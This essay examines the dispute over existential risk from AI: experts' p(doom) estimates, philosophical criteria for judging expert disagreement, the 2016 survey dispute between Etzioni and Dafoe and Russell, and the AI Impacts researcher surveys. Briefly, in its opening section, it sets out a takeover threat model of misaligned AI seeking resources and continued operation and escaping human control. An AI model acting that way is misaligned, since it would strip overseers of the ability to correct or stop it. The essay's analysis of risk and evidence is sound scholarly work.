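# Debating Catastrophic AI Risk and Measuring Expert Concern

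## What is disputed, and how outsiders can judge expert opinion

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. Some of the best-known scientists in the field take this risk very seriously, and others think it is close to baseless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun's estimate was below 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton's was 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio's was 20%. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, gave 99.9%.

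Bengio's estimate of the risk is more than two thousand times LeCun's. An outsider can't learn how worried to be by asking a single expert, because the answer depends on which expert they ask.

### The claim and the numbers

The worry behind the higher estimates usually runs like this:

1. Companies build AI systems far more capable than people. This could happen quickly if AI systems start doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement).
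2. Some of these systems pursue goals that differ from what people intended. Researchers call this misalignment.
3. People fail to correct the systems or shut them down, which is loss of control. Many who expect this appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation.

Catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk. It covers very large harms, whether or not they end in extinction, but writers differ on how large the harm must be. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population and use the term only for disasters from which humanity could recover.

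Part of the spread in p(doom) comes from loose definitions. As Grey and Segerie point out, many experts give no time frame, "doom" can mean extinction or something short of it, and the estimates are very sensitive to assumptions about how AI will develop. Bengio's 20% allowed for people turning AI against humanity, a different route from the one above. The 46% listed for Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was his probability that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% for an AI takeover. Definitions don't explain the whole spread, though, since LeCun and Yampolskiy would be far apart under any definition of "doom".

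### Four questions that debaters run together

Some critics deny that the risk exists. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. They also cite critics who call the idea of AI beyond human control scientifically unfounded. But their review assesses how well academics have argued, and a risk can be real even if its advocates argue badly. Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Their review also left out blogs and books, where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place.

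The size of the risk is a separate question, and people disagree about whether to put a number on it at all. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise, when nobody has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. They are right that listeners hear more precision than there is. But neither objection is evidence for a lower number, and calling the risk "small but real" is also an estimate, which nobody can check. Timeframes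 are also easily changed when estimates are repeated. Shendruk restated Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

Tom Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This statement is about timing but includes no number, and it concerns loss of control, which need not mean that everyone dies.

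The size of the risk does not by itself determine what to do about it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could take 0.1% off the probability of extinction, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. By that reckoning, someone who thinks the risk is small can still favour large efforts to reduce it. Someone else who thinks the risk is enormous may believe that no treaty would hold. Debaters often confuse the question of what to do with the question of whether the risk is real. The distraction argument, for instance, is that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from harms AI causes now. This argument concerns what to do, but people offer it as though it settled whether the risk exists.

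### What each kind of evidence is good for

Only surveys are designed to measure the opinion of a whole profession. Researchers ask a defined group a fixed question and measure the average and spread of the answers. The results can be misleading if people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't (non-response bias), and a low response rate leaves more room for this. They can also be misleading if the answers shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter (framing effects). Even a flawless survey would measure only what the profession thinks, including members who have given the question little thought.

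A forecast comes with a date and a definition so that people can score it later. Superforecasters are identified this way, by their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Scoring doesn't work well for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival would reveal very little about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster put the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 10%. Survival was 99% likely on the first view and 90% likely on the second, so it favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

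Signatures are weaker evidence of how strong or widespread expert concern is. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, addressed to the society's president. The letter shows that 42 eminent people were willing to sign that statement. However, two people could honestly sign it while differing tenfold on the probability of disaster, and the list of names doesn't show how many people declined.

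Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of text, left Anthropic that same month. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote as he left that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was no marketing stunt. He gave up his job, which is evidence that he, at least, was sincere, and he was in a position to hear what colleagues said in private. This doesn't establish that he and they are right about the risk.

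Debates bring out arguments and sometimes reveal a crux, a question whose answer would change a participant's mind about the main dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents deliberately look for cruxes by designing and carrying out a study together.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could have good reason to believe one expert over another. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none he trusts, and no time to become an expert before he must decide. Much of what the experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice can't tell whether it is true. Goldman lists five things the novice can look at instead: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

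Arguments can help even a listener who can't follow them fully. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and he never rebuts hers, a novice may infer that she knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and treats it warily, since a well-coached witness can also sound quick and smooth. Gowers describes a similar situation from the losing side. He pictures argument in layers, starting with the objections that jump to mind, followed by the standard replies, then the replies to those. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Gowers's main point was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anybody. The recording never appeared, and Gowers thinks this was probably because he had offered little beyond the first layer. A novice listener could have noticed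 that without knowing who was right. But having more layers of replies doesn't guarantee that a view is correct, because a community that has argued for twenty years will have answers even to valid objections.

**Agreement** looks like the easiest thing to use: count heads. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To see why they add nothing, let H be the claim in dispute. An expert X who believes H should move a listener's odds by the ratio

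P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the listener multiplies by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y copies X, both of these probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, whether or not H is true, because both probabilities are then 0.8 and the ratio is still 1.

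A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether experts judge independently. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears ten experts endorse it, each of whom is right 60% of the time. One expert's opinion multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If all ten judged independently, their opinions together multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the listener should be 98% sure. If nine copied the tenth, the listener should be 60% sure, the same as after hearing one expert. Most real cases lie in between. For example, if each of the nine agrees with the tenth 90% of the time when the tenth is right and 80% of the time when the tenth is wrong, the listener should be about 81% sure.

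Nobody knows where AI researchers fall on this scale. They read the same papers and one another's posts, and Gowers admits that he finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he has worked out himself. His opinion could still provide some extra evidence. Goldman counts a person as partly independent if he hears another's reasons, looks for flaws in them and only then agrees. Hinton's estimate depends on other people's opinions in a less obvious way. He said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to allow for the views of others. Counting the lower figure alongside the sceptics' own opinions therefore counts the sceptics twice.

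David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add weight and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower does seem to add something, at least when he chose his guru carefully, because his choice is a judgement of the guru's competence that a novice who knows nothing about either man can use. The ten-expert sum still holds, provided the novice knows that the followers would have copied their source regardless.

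Credentials such as degrees and prizes do little to settle this dispute. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about the risk, yet they share an award for the same body of work on neural networks. The award committee did not assess their predictions about the future of humanity.

**Interests** are often easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared studies of new cancer drugs and found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the AI dispute, the usual suspicion is that warnings are advertising. The Fellows tried to address this by stating that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Ben Green announced their letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), a post on the blog of Terence Tao, who supported the letter but could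 not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

That deals with money from AI companies, but people on every side have other interests. Goldman warns that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to win funding, which could apply to people who study AI risk. A company scientist who plays down the risk may be worried about regulation. Mathematicians have something at stake too. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and promptly left mathematics for AI safety, told people that he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. Experts who are independent of AI companies may also not be independent of one another, as the ten-expert calculation requires, since forty-two colleagues in one discipline have presumably talked to each other.

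**Track records** are perhaps the novice's best evidence, in Goldman's view. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody will ever check a record of predicted extinctions this way, so Gold has a strong point. But people can check how well experts predicted the steps along the way. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. Such errors are a reason to distrust confident claims that capable AI is far off, but they aren't evidence about what goals such AI would have or whether people could stop it.

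### Is building AI the right expertise?

Goldman's method assumes that somebody is an expert on the question. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) discusses people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, but medical studies did not support his claim. Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill in interpreting it. Many important questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from several fields.

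Predicting the long-run effects of AI requires knowledge from many fields. Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about how training affects a system's behaviour. Economists, political scientists and soldiers are better placed to judge how fast firms would hand over power to such systems, whether governments would step in, and what it would take to defeat an army. People who build AI are therefore experts on only part of the problem, and so is an economist who dismisses the risk without knowing how the systems work.

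Ballantyne thinks that trespassers' defences seldom succeed. They may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that their own evidence is conclusive, but then it is hard to explain why the dispute continues. More often they say that their skills carry over. Ballantyne cites psychology experiments in which skills seem to help less the further people move from their own subject. In one, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. In another, historians with no training in American history handled documents from the American Revolution better than high-school students did, but less well than specialists.

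Mathematicians are a difficult test case for judging expert opinion. Green writes that they "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is a cause for worry. They are experts on how good AI has become at mathematics, but mostly not on whether a very capable system would have dangerous goals. Ballantyne would let them keep to the narrower question, or say that this pace is alarming if others show that such systems can't be controlled. He also separates investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and he objects only to the confidence. That objection should trouble both LeCun and Yampolskiy. Much of the dispute is about who has the burden of proof. A sceptic could answer Ballantyne that anyone should start by giving an unprecedented disaster a tiny probability. The reply would be that nobody has built anything more capable than people before,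 so there is no ordinary starting point.

People can also abuse the charge of trespassing. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. He reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, which is a little unfair, since Ballantyne suspects that we must trespass to answer most important questions. But Smith's question is a good one for AI risk, because no established field owns the subject and each camp can call the other the trespasser. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but must also know how and to whom to defer, and take the existing debate very seriously.

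Ballantyne advises experts never to trespass alone, and to test their answers on a colleague from the other field. For AI risk, it would help if the colleague also disagreed with them. A worried computer scientist who checks his political claims with an equally worried political scientist will learn some facts but may hear little criticism.

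## The 2016 exchange over whether AI experts were worried

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), surveyed AI experts about what they expected from machines as capable as people. They sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) answered. Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the dangers of AI much cleverer than humans. They published the full account in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

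In one question, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist. They defined this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Later surveys used a stricter definition of the same term. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. These are slightly early because the calculation left out respondents who ticked "never", as 16.5% did at the 90% mark.

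A separate question was about consequences. Respondents were to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to split 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad". The groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
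|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Artificial General Intelligence conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

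The percentages in the last two columns are averages of the probabilities experts gave, not the share of experts who expected a catastrophe. The average would be 18% if every expert gave that answer, but also if 18 in a hundred were certain of a catastrophe and the other 82 ruled it out.

Luke Muehlhauser got this right in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long warned about AI, so he had a motive to pick the most alarming figure. But he reported the 8% average from the most-cited authors and added that AI scientists are not experts at long-term forecasting.

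### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

On 20 September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He was tired of press stories about killer AI and blamed many of them on Bostrom's influence. He also thought Bostrom's survey data were poor, so he had collected his own.

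In March of that year the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to AI. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills, and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

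Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41%. The research group AI Impacts keeps a record of the poll, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the split in percentages, which convert easily into people:

- In the next 10 years: nobody
- In the next 10–25 years: 7.5%, or six people
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%, or 54 people
- Never: 25%, or 20 people

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". This describes the Fellows' views on timing fairly, if loosely. The Fellows may have been more sceptical than the options let them show. One respondent, who wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never", had to choose the same option as someone who expected superintelligence in 26 years.

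Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about threats, so his survey does not support the headline or the subtitle's claim that among people who should know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity".

### What a date can't tell you

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was unusually well placed to object because he was one of the 80 respondents. He had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried.

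Russell's case is enough to show that the inference fails. A little arithmetic shows how badly. The probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe is

P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it).

A question about dates addresses only the first factor. Suppose two Fellows both expect superintelligence in 2060, but one puts the chance that it would kill everyone at 50% and the other at 0.1%. Both would tick "more than 25 years", so the results would not distinguish them.

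"Never" is different because it makes the first factor zero. A person who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to fear it, though they might still fear less capable systems. So Etzioni's poll shows that a quarter of the respondents saw no threat from superintelligence. It shows nothing about the other three-quarters. The share of respondents who thought superintelligence endangered humanity could have been anywhere from 0% to 75%, so the poll doesn't establish that few did.

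People had long asked the two questions separately. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Michie asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Long timelines and worry evidently coexisted in the profession well before Bostrom wrote his book.

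Bostrom was also concerned about human-level AI without expecting it soon. Dafoe and Russell quote him denying that his argument depends on a breakthrough being close, and saying that the median dates in his own survey put too little weight on late arrival. Muehlhauser, writing for the World Economic Forum, had made the same point two years before Etzioni's article. He and Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists typically did, but they wanted safety work to begin anyway because they thought that work would take several decades.

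Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing, and the results support this. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median most-cited author gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2050, and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, since 25 years from the poll was 2041. The poll mostly confirmed Bostrom's data, although Etzioni had presented it as a correction.

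### Did the most-cited researchers see a threat?

Dafoe and Russell cited Müller and Bostrom's survey question about consequences to show that experts were worried. They reported that more than half of the respondents from the most-cited group gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

This is much better evidence than a question about dates, but it is weaker than it sounds. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and Dafoe and Russell didn't mention the response rate. They also combined two very different answers, a future that is bad on balance and an existential catastrophe. The first could involve mass unemployment and constant surveillance without human extinction. This group's average probability for existential catastrophe was 8%, which hardly supports "no threat" but is much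 lower than a reader might infer from the combined figure.

Dafoe's byline listed only his post at Yale, but he was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute, FHI, which mentioned this when it announced the article. Readers might have wanted to know about the affiliation, because it is a reason to look more closely at his choice of statistics. It doesn't affect the argument about timing, which anyone can check without trusting him.

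### Where timing does matter

Etzioni's position was more defensible than his headline. Near the end of his article, he listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the "many valid concerns about AI", which is hard to reconcile with that headline. In an interview with Joe Carmichael for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called the danger a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He rejected the idea that it was urgent.

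The date of superintelligence affects how urgent safety research is. If superintelligence is 40 years away and making it safe takes 30 years of research, the work has to start within a decade. If the research takes five years, people can wait 35 years, and they may do better by waiting, since research on machines that nobody knows how to build could easily prove useless. Etzioni and Muehlhauser could therefore have agreed on the date and still disagreed about what to do in 2016, depending on how long they thought the research would take. Unfortunately, neither survey included a question about that, though their disagreement seems to depend mainly on it.

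Dafoe and Russell answered the point about urgency by comparing AI risk to climate change, where few people would ignore a catastrophe merely because it was more than 25 years away. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks distance is a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't show how much to do now. Climate scientists already knew what was causing the problem, while AI researchers in 2016 could only guess at the design of a superintelligent machine.

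They also cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example is a good warning to the 20 Fellows who answered "never", but it is much less useful for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because it is a single famous case and people don't tell stories about predicted inventions that failed to appear.

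Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions often leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody would tell a nuclear engineer to stop studying meltdowns because electricity is useful. They were right, though benefits matter when deciding how much risk to accept.

### Etzioni's objection to the sample

Etzioni said that Bostrom's book presented the survey without giving response rates or the wording of the questions, and made no allowance for data collected in Greece. Müller and Bostrom's paper includes the response rates and the full questionnaire. The response rates are also on PT-AI, the website of the Thessaloniki conference series.

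The focus on the Greek data was misleading. The Thessaloniki meeting took place in Greece, but the group of Greek researchers supplied only 26 of the 170 answers. That group gave existential catastrophe the lowest average probability of any group, so dropping its answers would have made the overall result more alarming.

A better objection would have been that the sample leaned towards people committed to building machines with broad, human-like abilities. Participants from the conference on artificial general intelligence, which drew such people, supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%. They gave the earliest median date and the highest average probability of catastrophe. Together with the Thessaloniki participants they made up two-thirds of the sample, and Müller and Bostrom had between them organised or hosted both events. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex later praised a larger survey,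 which AI Impacts ran in 2016 with Dafoe among its collaborators, partly because it "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences". Because of this imbalance, the overall 18% for existential catastrophe deserves less attention than the 8% from the most-cited authors.

Non-response might also have biased the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the published dates were too early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who hadn't replied. Three then responded, and the two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did. That is mildly reassuring, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three answers can't rule out a bias.

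Etzioni's sampling was better. He polled one clearly defined group of distinguished researchers, whom he had not recruited at his own conference, and 41% of them replied. But he drew a conclusion about a question he hadn't asked them, so the better sample doesn't support it.

### The apology, and the headlines

*MIT Technology Review* printed a response from Etzioni beneath Dafoe and Russell's article of 2 November 2016. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, having already apologised to Bostrom by email. He agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that claims about AI risk should rest on data. Their main charge was that he had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about when superintelligence would arrive. He neither defended nor retracted that inference, and wrote only that they differed on many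 details and that "time will tell".

Dafoe and Russell had also been ungenerous. They accused Etzioni of springing a "trap" on his respondents, which implied that he had planned the misreading. Carelessness explains it just as well, and the accusation made it easier for him to respond to their tone and ignore their argument.

By then other outlets had repeated the claim. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, ran the poll under the heading *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, followed by "Not much". It reported that 92% of the experts thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. That phrase was Etzioni's interpretation of the Fellows' answers, and the poll did not include it as an option.

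Both articles have also circulated under other titles. In 2019, AI Impacts listed Etzioni's under the softer title *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, and the reply as *Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Two authors could truthfully say "We are worried" about themselves, but claiming that "the experts are worried" requires a survey. The best one available had 29 answers from leading researchers, who gave catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

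Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would also have overstated the result, since people can expect superintelligence without thinking that nothing could prevent it. An accurate headline for Etzioni's poll would have been "Most AI Fellows expect superintelligence, but not within 25 years". Reporting on both timing and danger requires asking about both, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did in a much larger 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

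## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers about AI timelines and risks in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published results are from October 2023 and cover 2,778 researchers. Their median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A series of headlines about a "5 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity appeared the following January, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

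Grace has not yet published the 2024 results. AlexChalk asked for newer data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". She still promised them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long defence of her methods.

The published figures therefore describe what researchers thought three years ago, and opinion in this field can change quickly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, Grace's team asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. The two questions are too different to show a trend, but the 2023 answers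 may well understate how worried researchers are now.

### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace's team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The two earlier published waves had covered only two venues. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 of the people reached (15%) answered.

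The team tried to get replies from people with no special interest in the subject. It first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes, so $50 works out to nearly $190 an hour. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it included the names and affiliations of some team members and links to past surveys.

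Most respondents saw only a random selection of the questions, so the people who answered any one question are a fair sample of all the respondents. Random assignment also let the team word the same question differently for different groups, to see whether the wording changed the answers.

### The questions about catastrophe

Every respondent got a version of Müller and Bostrom's question, in which they assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes. The surveys reworded the worst outcome as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and redefined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

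Near the end of the survey, each person also got one of three questions about extinction. The first asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The second asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but asked only about the next 100 years.

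| 2023 question | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | plotted only | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | plotted only | 41% |

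Most of these figures are from Grace and colleagues, who plot the means for the three extinction questions in a chart but don't give the numbers. The 16.2% figure appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard that reused the first extinction question.

The median probability given for extinction from loss of control of AI was 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction from AI advances in general. A consistent person couldn't think the first more likely than the second, because loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Most of the gap comes from people's preference for round numbers. On the general question, 47% of people gave 10% or more, and since the median was 5%, at most 3% can have given anything in between. If the share giving 10% or more rises just above half, the median therefore moves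 from 5% to 10%. That share was 51% on the control question, and with groups of this size a difference of four points could be chance. The medians don't show that researchers think loss of control is twice as dangerous as everything else about AI.

The means are more puzzling, at 9% on the question everyone answered, about "extremely bad" outcomes, and 16.2% on the general extinction question. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines would arrive, so one would expect the first mean to be higher. Some people may have been thinking of disasters caused by weaker AI, but that would explain the gap only if they thought such disasters very likely. Perhaps dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people think about the good ones, while a question about extinction alone does not. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as "mostly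 consistent", which is fair for the medians but not for these two means.

### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

Someone who thinks the risk is small can't answer less than 0%, but someone who is very worried can go all the way up to 100%. A minority of high answers can therefore pull the mean far above the median. Here is an invented set of 100 answers that fits the published figures for the general question:

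- 30 people answer 1%
- 23 people answer 5%
- 22 people answer 10%
- 15 people answer 30%
- 10 people answer 80%

The 50th and 51st answers in order of size are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 1,615, so the mean is about 16%. The answers of the ten most worried people account for 800 of the 1,615, or about half. If they had all said 20%, the mean would have been about 10% and the median would still have been 5%.

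The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is the probability of catastrophe you would hold if you had no idea which respondents to trust and picked one at random to believe. But the mean gives a great deal of influence to a few people, who may have thought harder than their colleagues or may just be alarmed.

A median can also stay the same when the answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016, partly because so many people answer 5%.

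Over the same fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, yet on average they gave slightly less weight to the worst outcome. This makes it harder to justify inferring how worried researchers are from when they expect the technology to arrive, as Etzioni did in 2016.

### Two dates for nearly the same thing

Grace's team asked one random group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked another group the same question about every *occupation*, and called this milestone full automation of labour. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

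The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on all tasks by 2047 and on all occupations by 2116. Every published wave has had a gap of more than sixty years:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | late 2130s | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science carries on without major disruption. The question about occupations followed several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all of them. (The most popular kind of answer was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own.)

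An even smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34. The widely cited estimate of 2047 combines the results of both methods.

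To combine the forecasts, Grace's team fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

So it would be a mistake to plan around 2047, or to quote it without also quoting 2116. Framing effects this large suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and came up with one on the spot, based on whatever the question made them think of. The same is probably true of many answers about extinction, though the framing effects there are smaller. Three of the four extinction questions had a median answer of 5% and the other had 10%, and on each of them more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%.

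### What the other 85% might think

Out of every 100 researchers the team could reach, 15 answered and 85 did not. Suppose that half of the 15 put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. That makes 7.5 people. If none of the other 85 agree with them, the share among all 100 is 7.5%. If all 85 agree, it is 92.5%. In symbols,

share of all researchers = (0.15 × 0.5) + (0.85 × *u*),

where *u* is the unknown share among those who didn't answer. Logic allows *u* to be anything from 0 to 1, so the replies alone can't settle whether most AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more.

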